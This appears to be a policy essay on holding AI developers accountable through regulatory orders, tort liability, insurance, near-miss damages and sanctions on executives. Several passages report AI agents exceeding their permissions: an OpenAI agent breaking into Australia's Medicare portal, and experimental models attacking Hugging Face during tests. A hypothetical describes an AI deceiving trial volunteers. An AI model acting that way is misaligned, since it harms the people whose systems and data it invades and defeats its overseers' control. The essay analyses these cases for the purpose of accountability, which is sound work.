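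California's leverage was probably greatest before the deal closed. In September 2025, while the review was under way, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman about the safety of children using chatbots, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Some of OpenAI's top people had also met with his staff. A year later he was accusing the company of stonewalling. The subjects were different, and any company is more guarded when it expects a lawsuit. Still, OpenAI needed Bonta's review to go well in 2025, while in 2026 it mostly wanted his scrutiny to end.

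### The Medicare breach

OpenAI faced a much milder response in Australia. In June 2026 one of its agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules for AI, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

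The three-month delay exposes a gap in ordinary data-protection law. Australia's breach-notification rules, like most others, require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, but not the organisation that broke in, presumably because legislators didn't expect intruders to report themselves. Criminal law also fits poorly, because hacking offences generally require a person to have intended the unauthorised access, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did.

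New rules may help with the next incident, but they don't penalise this one. OpenAI could still face a penalty for it in San Francisco, since California's allegation about foreign health databases seems to include the incident.

### Grok's sexualised images

Governments acted much faster against Grok. Around the end of 2025, people on Elon Musk's social network X began using the chatbot to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within a week.

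X had already limited the image generator to paying customers. On 14 January it said Grok would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks later that month after X promised safeguards, and Indonesia did the same on 1 February, on the condition that X kept its promises. But when Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they said the person had not consented.

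X's new limits can't be credited to the blocks alone, because X was also under pressure from authorities elsewhere. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, which can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California began investigating on the day X announced the limits. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6%.

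Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision by the time Indonesia lifted the last of the three blocks. These cases can take years. The Commission opened an earlier investigation of X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. Such investigations can examine whether a safeguard works, which the countries that blocked Grok largely took on trust, but they are too slow to protect people whose pictures are already circulating.

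### Italy's order and Italy's fine

Italy used both kinds of sanction against OpenAI over ChatGPT. In March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and a button for users to confirm their age.

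In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, failing to report a 2023 data leak and lacking proper age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy over the period in question. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

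| Case | Speed | Sanction | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach, 2026 | Government unaware for three months | Public criticism, plans for tougher rules | None that can be traced to Australia |
| Grok, national blocks, 2026 | About two weeks | Temporary loss of three markets | Limits on image editing, with gaps |
| Grok, British and EU investigations, 2026 | Opened within weeks, decisions much slower | Fines of up to 10% and 6% of revenue possible | Added to the pressure for those limits |
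| Italy's order, 2023 | Ten days | Loss of the Italian market for four weeks | New privacy notices and controls |
| Italy's fine, 2024 | 21 months | €15 million, later annulled | OpenAI had already made its main changes |

Orders changed conduct in these cases and fines did not, but the comparison overstates how well orders work. Regulators can get a quick response when the remedy is a new button or a filter. Securing an environment that contains hundreds of capable agents is a research problem, and OpenAI could not have solved it in four weeks, whoever ordered it to. The blocks also caused little disruption for the governments that imposed them. Indonesia's ministries did not depend on Grok, and ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy acted against it.

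Italy and the three Asian countries risked mistakes by acting quickly, before anyone had tested the evidence in court. Those mistakes were tolerable because the orders were easy to reverse. Wrongly stopping a training run would do more harm, so a judge in California will probably want to hear OpenAI's side at length, and the company will go on training models in the meantime.

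## Can people who are harmed make developers pay?

The civil penalties that California wants from OpenAI would go into public funds. A company whose systems the agents damaged would have to bring its own claim under tort law, which lets people sue over harm wrongly done to them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that an industry may find it harder to capture the many state courts that hear such claims than to capture a single agency.

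### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to compare the prices of medical equipment. The agent breaks into a hospital's computers to find out what the hospital pays, and corrupts some records on the way. A patient then receives the wrong dose of a drug and sues the developer. What the patient has to prove depends on which rule the court applies:

| Rule | What the patient must prove | Main obstacle in the United States |
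|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused a foreseeable injury | Identifying the precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken |
| Product liability | The agent is a product with a defect, and the defect caused the injury | Courts may not regard software as a product |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity is abnormally dangerous, and the danger that makes it so caused the injury | Courts rarely add new activities to the list |

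The default claim is negligence. Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people, so someone who is harmed doesn't need a contract with the developer to sue. To decide whether the developer was careless, a court will look at industry standards, and it will usually treat a breach of a safety law as strong evidence. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though many other tugs had none. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite that case to argue that voluntary standards for AI already carry some legal force, because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable.

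The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask questions that are too narrow in negligence cases. After a driver hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual tests on its AI agent, but not whether it should have released an agent that nobody fully understood.

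Product liability claims focus on the agent's design rather than the developer's conduct. Many American states require the claimant to show that a safer design was feasible, such as an agent that asks its user before logging in to anyone else's computers. This can be almost as hard to prove as negligence.

Strict liability makes the developer pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. American law already applies it to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, and Weil wants courts to apply it to companies that develop frontier AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, but note that courts usually refuse to apply the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. By that reasoning, strict liability is a better fit for an attack like the one in July, by experimental models that OpenAI had not released, than for harm caused by the agent in this example.

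American courts seldom let anyone recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger. The hospital may therefore get nothing for the operations it had to cancel, unless the court regards its corrupted records as damaged property.

### Where the law stands

American courts have decided very little about general-purpose AI. One important ruling involved Character.AI, an app whose users talk to chatbots, many modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the app's developer in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

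No appeals court will review that ruling, because Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Most viable tort claims settle, which spares both sides a trial but doesn't clarify the law for later families and developers.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. To win compensation from a developer, claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is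 likely and technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult.

A patient in Europe would therefore have a stronger case than one in the United States. The hospital would have no case under the directive, which compensates only individuals. The directive also does not cover damage caused by products that nobody has put on the market or into use, so it probably doesn't apply to experimental models that escape during testing. A developer can avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. AI developers are well placed to use this defence, though EU countries can restrict it.

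The hospital would have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but Kierans and colleagues note that the Commission abandoned the plan in early 2025.

### The judgment-proof problem

A victory in court is worth little if the developer can't pay. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how this affects deterrence.

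Suppose a firm worth $100 billion could cause a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The chance of this is 2 in 1,000 each year, and a safeguard would cut it to 1 in 1,000. The safeguard's yearly value is then:

- to society, 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- to the firm, 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The firm will pay at most $100 million a year for a safeguard that is worth $1 billion to everyone combined. In general, a firm with assets *A* that could cause a larger harm *H* counts only *A*/*H* of that harm, which here is a tenth. If the catastrophe would do $2 trillion of damage instead, the firm would still pay at most $100 million a year.

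A tenth is also an upper limit, because an AI company's market value consists largely of expected profits and the talents of its staff, and both may disappear after a disaster. Victims can't recover the shortfall from the shareholders, who can lose only what they invested.

Shavell also showed that such a firm may take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, the safeguard only reduces the expected bill of the firm in the example from $200 million to $100 million, because the firm still risks losing everything after installing it. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the safeguard saves it the full $200 million. The firm will therefore pay up to twice as much for the safeguard.

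This result counts against Weil's preference for strict liability, but only where courts know which safeguards to require, and with frontier AI they often won't know. A negligence rule also does little to stop a firm that follows best practice from releasing a model that is too dangerous to release at all.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require developers to carry insurance, as they require drivers to. If the firm in the example had to buy $500 billion of cover, and the premium reflected its risk, the safeguard would reduce the premium by about $500 million a year. The firm also saves $100 million on its own account, so it would now pay up to $600 million for the safeguard. An insurer with so much at stake would also want to inspect the firm's work.

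This depends on an insurer that can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it can't, it will charge both the same, and the careless one won't lower its premium by improving. Weil accepts that regulators would first need better ways to estimate the worst harm a model could do, and that insurers would need similar estimates to set premiums.

Insurers are nowhere near offering $1 trillion of cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and one of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.03% of $1 trillion. A law that required the full $1 trillion today would in effect ban frontier development. Some people would welcome that, but legislators who pass such a law should say openly that it amounts to a ban.

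### How nuclear operators share the bill

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the cost of a serious accident. It passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides two layers of cover. The operator of each large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $166 million for each of their reactors. The two layers total roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress can provide more.

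Pooling liability gives companies a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American operators set up an institute that inspects their plants, and its ratings affect their insurance premiums. AI developers might also be good at inspecting one another, since they understand one another's technology better than any regulator does.

About 95 reactors share the American nuclear liability pool, but there are only about six frontier AI developers. A similar pool of six developers contributing $10 billion each would cover 6% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Each developer would also owe the same amount whether it or a competitor had caused the accident, so the pool would give it little extra reason to be careful.

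Weil argues that the liability cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to deter harm. A $16 billion cap would reduce the weight that the firm in the example gives to a $1 trillion catastrophe from 10% to 1.6%. Kierans and colleagues think caps could still be useful as a reward for developers that adopt rigorous, certified safety practices. That exchange seems fair for nuclear power, but Weil doubts that anyone could yet write adequate safety rules for advanced AI.

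Even without a cap on liability, a company may be unable to pay the people it harms. Japanese law set no limit on the liability of Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima power station. After the 2011 meltdowns, Tepco could not afford what it owed, and it has paid victims tens of billions of dollars only because the government advanced most of the money.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes to make developers pay for catastrophes before they happen. In one of his examples, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, because the episode shows that the system can deceive people in ways its makers never intended, and a more cunning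 system might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

The arithmetic is simple. If *N* near misses happen for every catastrophe of size *H*, a court can make developers pay for the whole catastrophe by charging *H*/*N* for each near miss. For a catastrophe of $1 trillion:

| Near misses per catastrophe | Charge for each | Could a firm worth $100 billion pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | Yes |
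| 10 | $100 billion | Only by giving up everything it has |
| 1 | $1 trillion | No |

Weil recognises this limit. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

A court would also have to estimate *N*. If one in every 1,000 attacks like July's would turn into a $1 trillion catastrophe, OpenAI's charge would be $1 billion. If the figure is one in 100,000, the charge would be $10 million. No expert witness can currently tell a jury which figure is closer, and Weil names this kind of risk assessment as a priority for research.

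American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil's reasoning applies to careful developers as well. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the injured volunteers lost $1 million, this suggests a maximum of about $9 million. In 1993, however, the court had upheld punitive damages of $10 million where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. Weil's proposal would extend this use of potential harm a long way, since most of the people a catastrophe would endanger would not be among those suing.

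Large charges would also give developers another reason to conceal near misses, and nobody can sue over one that causes no loss.

### The case against relying on lawsuits

Van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law to supplement regulation, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. They expect claimants to struggle to prove what caused their losses. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Cases can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Judges sometimes refuse to impose enormous liability because they think it unfair, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than the company could pay. Some harms, such as election interference, don't leave any particular person with a loss to claim for.

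Weil concedes the point about elections and admits that liability can't follow a long chain of causes. If one developer publishes research that helps competitors catch up, for example, and a rushed competitor then injures someone, the victim can't sue the developer that published. He also accepts that liability won't make companies invest enough in safety research that benefits everyone.

His answer on catastrophes is the charge for near misses. He also argues more broadly that regulators can't write adequate rules, because nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe. Developers know their own systems best, he says, and will use that knowledge if they have to pay for any harm, whether or not they followed best practice. The slowness of the courts matters less on this view, since a company can fear a judgment that is years away. Van der Merwe and colleagues themselves observe that the prospect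 of a long lawsuit can strongly influence what companies do.

Weil's reply is convincing for harms a developer could afford to compensate. For catastrophes, it relies on damages that American courts would mostly refuse to award, so the case for regulation is much stronger there.

### Anthropic and the pirated books

A claim can threaten a developer even when each claimant has lost very little. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on the books was lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of millions of pirated copies. In July, he let the authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

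American copyright law sets damages for each registered work, and the owner doesn't have to prove the loss of a single sale. The minimum is normally $750 and the maximum is $30,000, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. About 482,000 works qualified:

| Damages per work | Total |
|---|---|
| $750 | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | $72 billion |

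Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. It could afford this, since investors had just valued it at $183 billion, but the maximum jury award might have ruined it. Because copyright law sets a range of damages for each work infringed, the claimants didn't have to prove the size of their loss or its cause, which are usually the hardest things to prove against AI developers.

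Legislators could do the same for safety. If a law set damages of $1,000 for each person whose medical records an AI agent exposed, an agent that broke into a hospital and exposed the records of 200,000 patients would cost its developer $200 million. At present, the amounts developers could have to pay bear little relation to the dangers. The most that Anthropic could have owed for pirating books was about 72,000 times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's AI safety law.

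### What the Character.AI sale leaves for claimants

Lawsuits can also change a product without a verdict. After families sued, Character.AI added messages directing users to mental health services and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Senators and regulators were also pressing the company, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

People with a valid claim may still not get paid. In August 2024, Google hired Character.AI's two founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology, and much of the money went to buy out investors. The deal came five months after Sewell Setzer's death and less than three months before his mother, Megan Garcia, sued both companies. Google joined the settlement, but anyone with a claim against Character.AI alone was now pursuing a company with much less to collect from.

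Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The costs were probably the bigger problem. The company spent about $7 million a month on computing in the first eight months of the year, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

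The auction of Character.AI's assets produced two winning bids. A new company called Smirks and Pangs offered just over $32 million for the app, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for some of Character.AI's own legal claims. The bids total about $52 million, of which at most $44.7 million is cash. That total is roughly a twentieth of Character.AI's $1 billion valuation in 2023.

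The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". If the court agrees, people whom the chatbots harmed before the sale will generally be unable to sue the new owner. They will have to claim a share of what the sale raises instead.

Others have claims on that money too. The company had more than $50 million of debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, it would lose over $20 million between the filing and the end of December, when the sale is planned to close. Lenders with collateral and the professionals running the bankruptcy are paid first. Injured people normally have the same priority as ordinary suppliers. If $25 million were left for $50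 million of ordinary debts and $100 million of injury claims, everyone would receive about 17 cents on the dollar.

The real figure could be higher or lower. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings about how Character.AI would treat the lawsuits. Families who have settled may be no safer than the rest, because any instalment the company still owed them when it filed for bankruptcy is probably just another debt. Claimants may recover more from its insurers, if it has suitable policies, or from other defendants such as Google, which Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't normally protect.

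The sale also creates a conflict between users with claims and users whose chats would be sold. Claimants benefit from a high price, and the app is presumably worth more with its users' chat histories. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belong to minors. They complained that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), they also said the company had told bidders about safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not disclosed to the court.

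Eight days later the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive accounts or data of users under 18. The deal still includes adults' chats and needs approval from a Delaware bankruptcy judge at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

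## Can the people who run an AI company be removed or punished?

When a regulator fines a company, the shareholders pay, and the executives responsible usually keep what they gained from the violation. Suppose a chief executive owns 0.5% of an AI developer and will get a $20 million bonus if it launches a model before a rival does. Skipping a $100 million safeguard would let the company launch first, but would carry a 10% chance of a $1 billion penalty. The expected penalty equals the saving, so on average skipping the safeguard doesn't change the value of the executive's shares, and the executive also gets the bonus.

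Some executives would lose even less from a fine on their company. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. If he still owns none, a fine on OpenAI would not directly cost him money.

Boards can punish executives by taking back their pay. After employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board took back about $69 million from the chief executive, John Stumpf. A regulator later banned him from banking, and he agreed to pay $17.5 million himself. But the board acted only after the scandal became public, so an executive who expects to avoid a scandal has little reason to fear losing pay.

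### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman in nine of its ten counts, all except fraud. Four of the nine allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive business practices, including collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The other five allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn users and public nuisance.

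A chief executive isn't liable for everything a company does, so Florida has to connect Altman to the harm. It alleges that he personally chose which features went into ChatGPT. It also alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

The last allegation matters most, but the complaint offers little support for it. It quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. This suggests that OpenAI rushed the tests, but it doesn't show who gave the order. Florida will need internal messages or testimony to prove who did.

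The state wants damages, including punitive damages, and permanent orders against the practices it describes. It also wants civil penalties for wilful violations. Florida counts a violation as wilful if the person should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state doesn't have to prove what Altman knew. It has not asked the court to remove him from his job. OpenAI might be able to pay some of what he owes, because companies often insure their officers and promise to cover their legal costs if they acted in good faith.

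The parties spent the case's first summer disputing which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July, arguing that the count about children's data depended on federal law. Florida called the move "preposterous", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

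On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. In the motion, he notes that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. A judge in central Florida may well hesitate to halt research in California before a trial.

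Florida prosecutors are also conducting a criminal investigation. It began after they read chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

### Executives who say they did not know

In the United States, executives of companies that sell food or medicine can be convicted of violations they didn't know about. In the early 1970s, inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The company's president, John Park, said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under this "responsible officer" doctrine, prosecutors need only show that an executive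 had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. Executives can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

Park's fine was $250, but later penalties have been harsher. Jack and Peter DeCoster, a father and son, ran an Iowa egg business that caused a salmonella outbreak. In 2016 an appeals court upheld their three-month prison sentences, although prosecutors had no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

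Prosecutors can't simply apply the doctrine to AI, because it needs an underlying crime. Selling contaminated food is a crime, but the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois contain only civil penalties for companies. Legislators would have to create an offence first. The doctrine would suit clear duties, such as keeping logs of AI agents during testing, much better than a vague duty to develop AI safely.

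Britain has tried a different approach in finance. Its Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016, in response to the financial crisis, and now covers most of the industry. A regulator must approve senior managers before they start, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm then breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Parliament had first planned to put the burden of proof on managers, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

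The regulators have punished very few people under these rules. The best-known cases are:

| Manager | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | Tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower | £642,430 fine in 2018 |
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | Did not make sure that a supplier was ready before the bank moved its computer systems | £81,620 fine in 2023 |
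| Jes Staley again | Let Barclays mislead a regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein | Ban and £1.8 million fine in 2023, which a tribunal cut to £1.1 million |

The TSB case is the closest to AI because a failed technology project kept many customers out of their accounts. The bank paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much as Abarca. Britain also made it a crime to cause a bank's failure through a reckless decision, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but prosecutors have apparently never used the law.

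A small number of cases could mean that managers behave well or that regulators rarely pursue them. In a 2020 survey by the Bank of England's supervisory arm, nearly all the firms said the regime had improved behaviour, though firms have good reason to tell their regulator that its rules work.

Legislators could copy two useful features of the British approach for AI. Firms are not allowed to pay a manager's fine, so the manager bears it personally. The statements of responsibility also specify in advance who answers for what, which eases Bovens's "problem of many hands". If OpenAI had been required to name the executive responsible for containing its agents during tests, investigators would have known whom to question first in July.

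### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone with hacking Hugging Face, because apparently no human intended the attack. Hugging Face didn't sue, but partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, calls this a rational choice for a smaller company, but argues that it leaves a gap only criminal law can fill.

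Slabe would have prosecutors prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
2. The company had developed and deployed the system, and deployment would include internal use.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe borrowed this structure from a 2023 British law that makes large organisations liable for failing to prevent fraud by their employees and others who act for them.

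The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has suggested the simpler fix of treating a company's AI like an employee. American companies are already criminally responsible for what employees do at work for the company's benefit. Slabe objects that such a rule would ignore the quality of the company's safeguards. A court would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns in the AI's behaviour, and prosecutors would have to match that behaviour to an existing crime. Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, reports that Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, wants penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. His proposal raises the same difficulty of deciding what it means for a chatbot to commit a crime.

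A major strength of Slabe's proposal is that it puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. OpenAI would have had to show a court why it thought its test environment was secure. After a conviction, the court could also order a model withdrawn, or put the company on probation and require it to build a proper safety programme.

The proposal's main weakness is that it would convict the company, so shareholders would still bear the fine. Slabe argues that a conviction harms officers' careers and reputations, but this doesn't always happen. Rolls-Royce, the British engine maker, agreed in 2017 to pay £497 million to settle a bribery case that included failing to prevent bribery. Two years later, British prosecutors closed their investigation of individuals without charging anyone. The offence also requires harm above the threshold, so it would not cover a reckless test that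 happened to do little damage.

Legislators could add an offence for individuals. Under workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, for example, company officers can face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death.

### Scapegoats, overcaution and proof

Personal punishment may fall on whoever is easiest to convict. After Volkswagen was caught cheating on diesel emissions tests, an American judge sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison in 2017. The trial of the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, didn't begin until 2024, and the German court soon suspended it because of his health. An AI company could similarly give its head of safety all the legal responsibility but no power to delay a launch. A regulator could prevent this by requiring that the legally responsible executive have the power to stop a launch.

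The threat of prison may also make executives too cautious. They could be jailed for a disaster but gain little when a model helps doctors, so they may hold back models that would do more good than harm. Slabe gives this as a reason to let careful companies escape conviction. The risk seems modest today because competition pushes companies so hard to release models. A greater worry is that capable people might refuse to become head of safety, or that lawyers might advise executives not to ask for bad news. Rules on record-keeping and protections for employees who speak up would make it harder for executives to avoid learning about problems.

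Fault is also hard to prove when experts disagree about what a careful developer would do. Reversing the burden of proof, as Slabe suggests, is reasonable for a company that faces a fine, but much harder to defend for a person who faces prison and should be presumed innocent. A sensible compromise would let regulators fine or ban executives who fail to take reasonable steps, and reserve prison for those who knowingly conceal a danger or lie to investigators.

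### Five days at OpenAI

A board can dismiss an executive without proving any crime. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who made the decision, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Florida's complaint quotes a board member who told The New Yorker that Altman "is unconstrained by truth".

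OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman, since a nonprofit has no shareholders who can overrule its directors. But it gave Microsoft, the company's largest investor, almost no warning and gave staff very little explanation. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Many also stood to lose money if the company collapsed, because that would end a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

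The board appointed two interim chief executives, then reinstated Altman under pressure within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Altman rejoined it in March 2024, after a law firm hired by the new board had reviewed his dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full text. According to the summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

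Employees and Microsoft therefore had the real power, because they could leave the board in charge of a company with no staff. The sanction's cost to the board, *k* in the earlier condition, was close to the whole value of OpenAI. A board could reduce that cost by having a successor ready and evidence it can show to staff, but it could do little about a rich investor willing to hire everyone.

The OpenAI Foundation, which kept control in the 2025 restructuring, can appoint and remove the business's directors, who can dismiss Altman. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring closed, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be judging their own decisions.

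### Who could remove Anthropic's leaders?

Anthropic has tried to keep investors from having the power to remove or punish the people who run it. It filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, with five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Control is split between a trust and a company owned by the founders.

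The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove these directors. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, and Anthropic says they don't share in its profits, so they don't personally lose money if a decision lowers the company's value.

The founders' company owns a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so the founders would win even if every other shareholder voted against them. Wise (2026) names the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the seven members of the founders' company in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that an eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not a member.

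| Action | Who can take it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | The board | Staff and investors may side with the chief executive, as they did at OpenAI |
| Replace most of the directors | The trust | The trustees depend largely on the company for information |
| Outvote the founders on other matters | Nobody | The founders' share always has a majority |
| End the founders' control | The founders | It ends only when fewer than three have remained in their company for 90 days |

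On paper, Amodei is easier to remove than Mark Zuckerberg, whose shares carry about 61% of the votes at Meta. The trust could elect directors who would dismiss Amodei, and the founders couldn't use their shares to block it. But the trustees would face the same threat of a mass departure of employees that defeated OpenAI's board, and they would know less about the company than directors do. No trust has tried to remove the head of a frontier developer, so nobody knows whether this one would.

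The trust may also be easier to weaken than it looks. The lawyers who drafted it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend its powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that investors might therefore be able to override the trustees, and that Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority must be. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's powers can still be amended. If an amendment needs a supermajority that includes the founders' votes, outside investors can no longer change the trust alone, but the trustees become more dependent on the founders they may need to restrain.

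The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing any votes. The pledge is generous and reduces the temptation to put profit first, but it also weakens fines as a sanction. A founder with 2% of the company would bear $40 million of a $2 billion fine. After giving away 80% of that stake, the founder would bear $8 million and have as much control as before.

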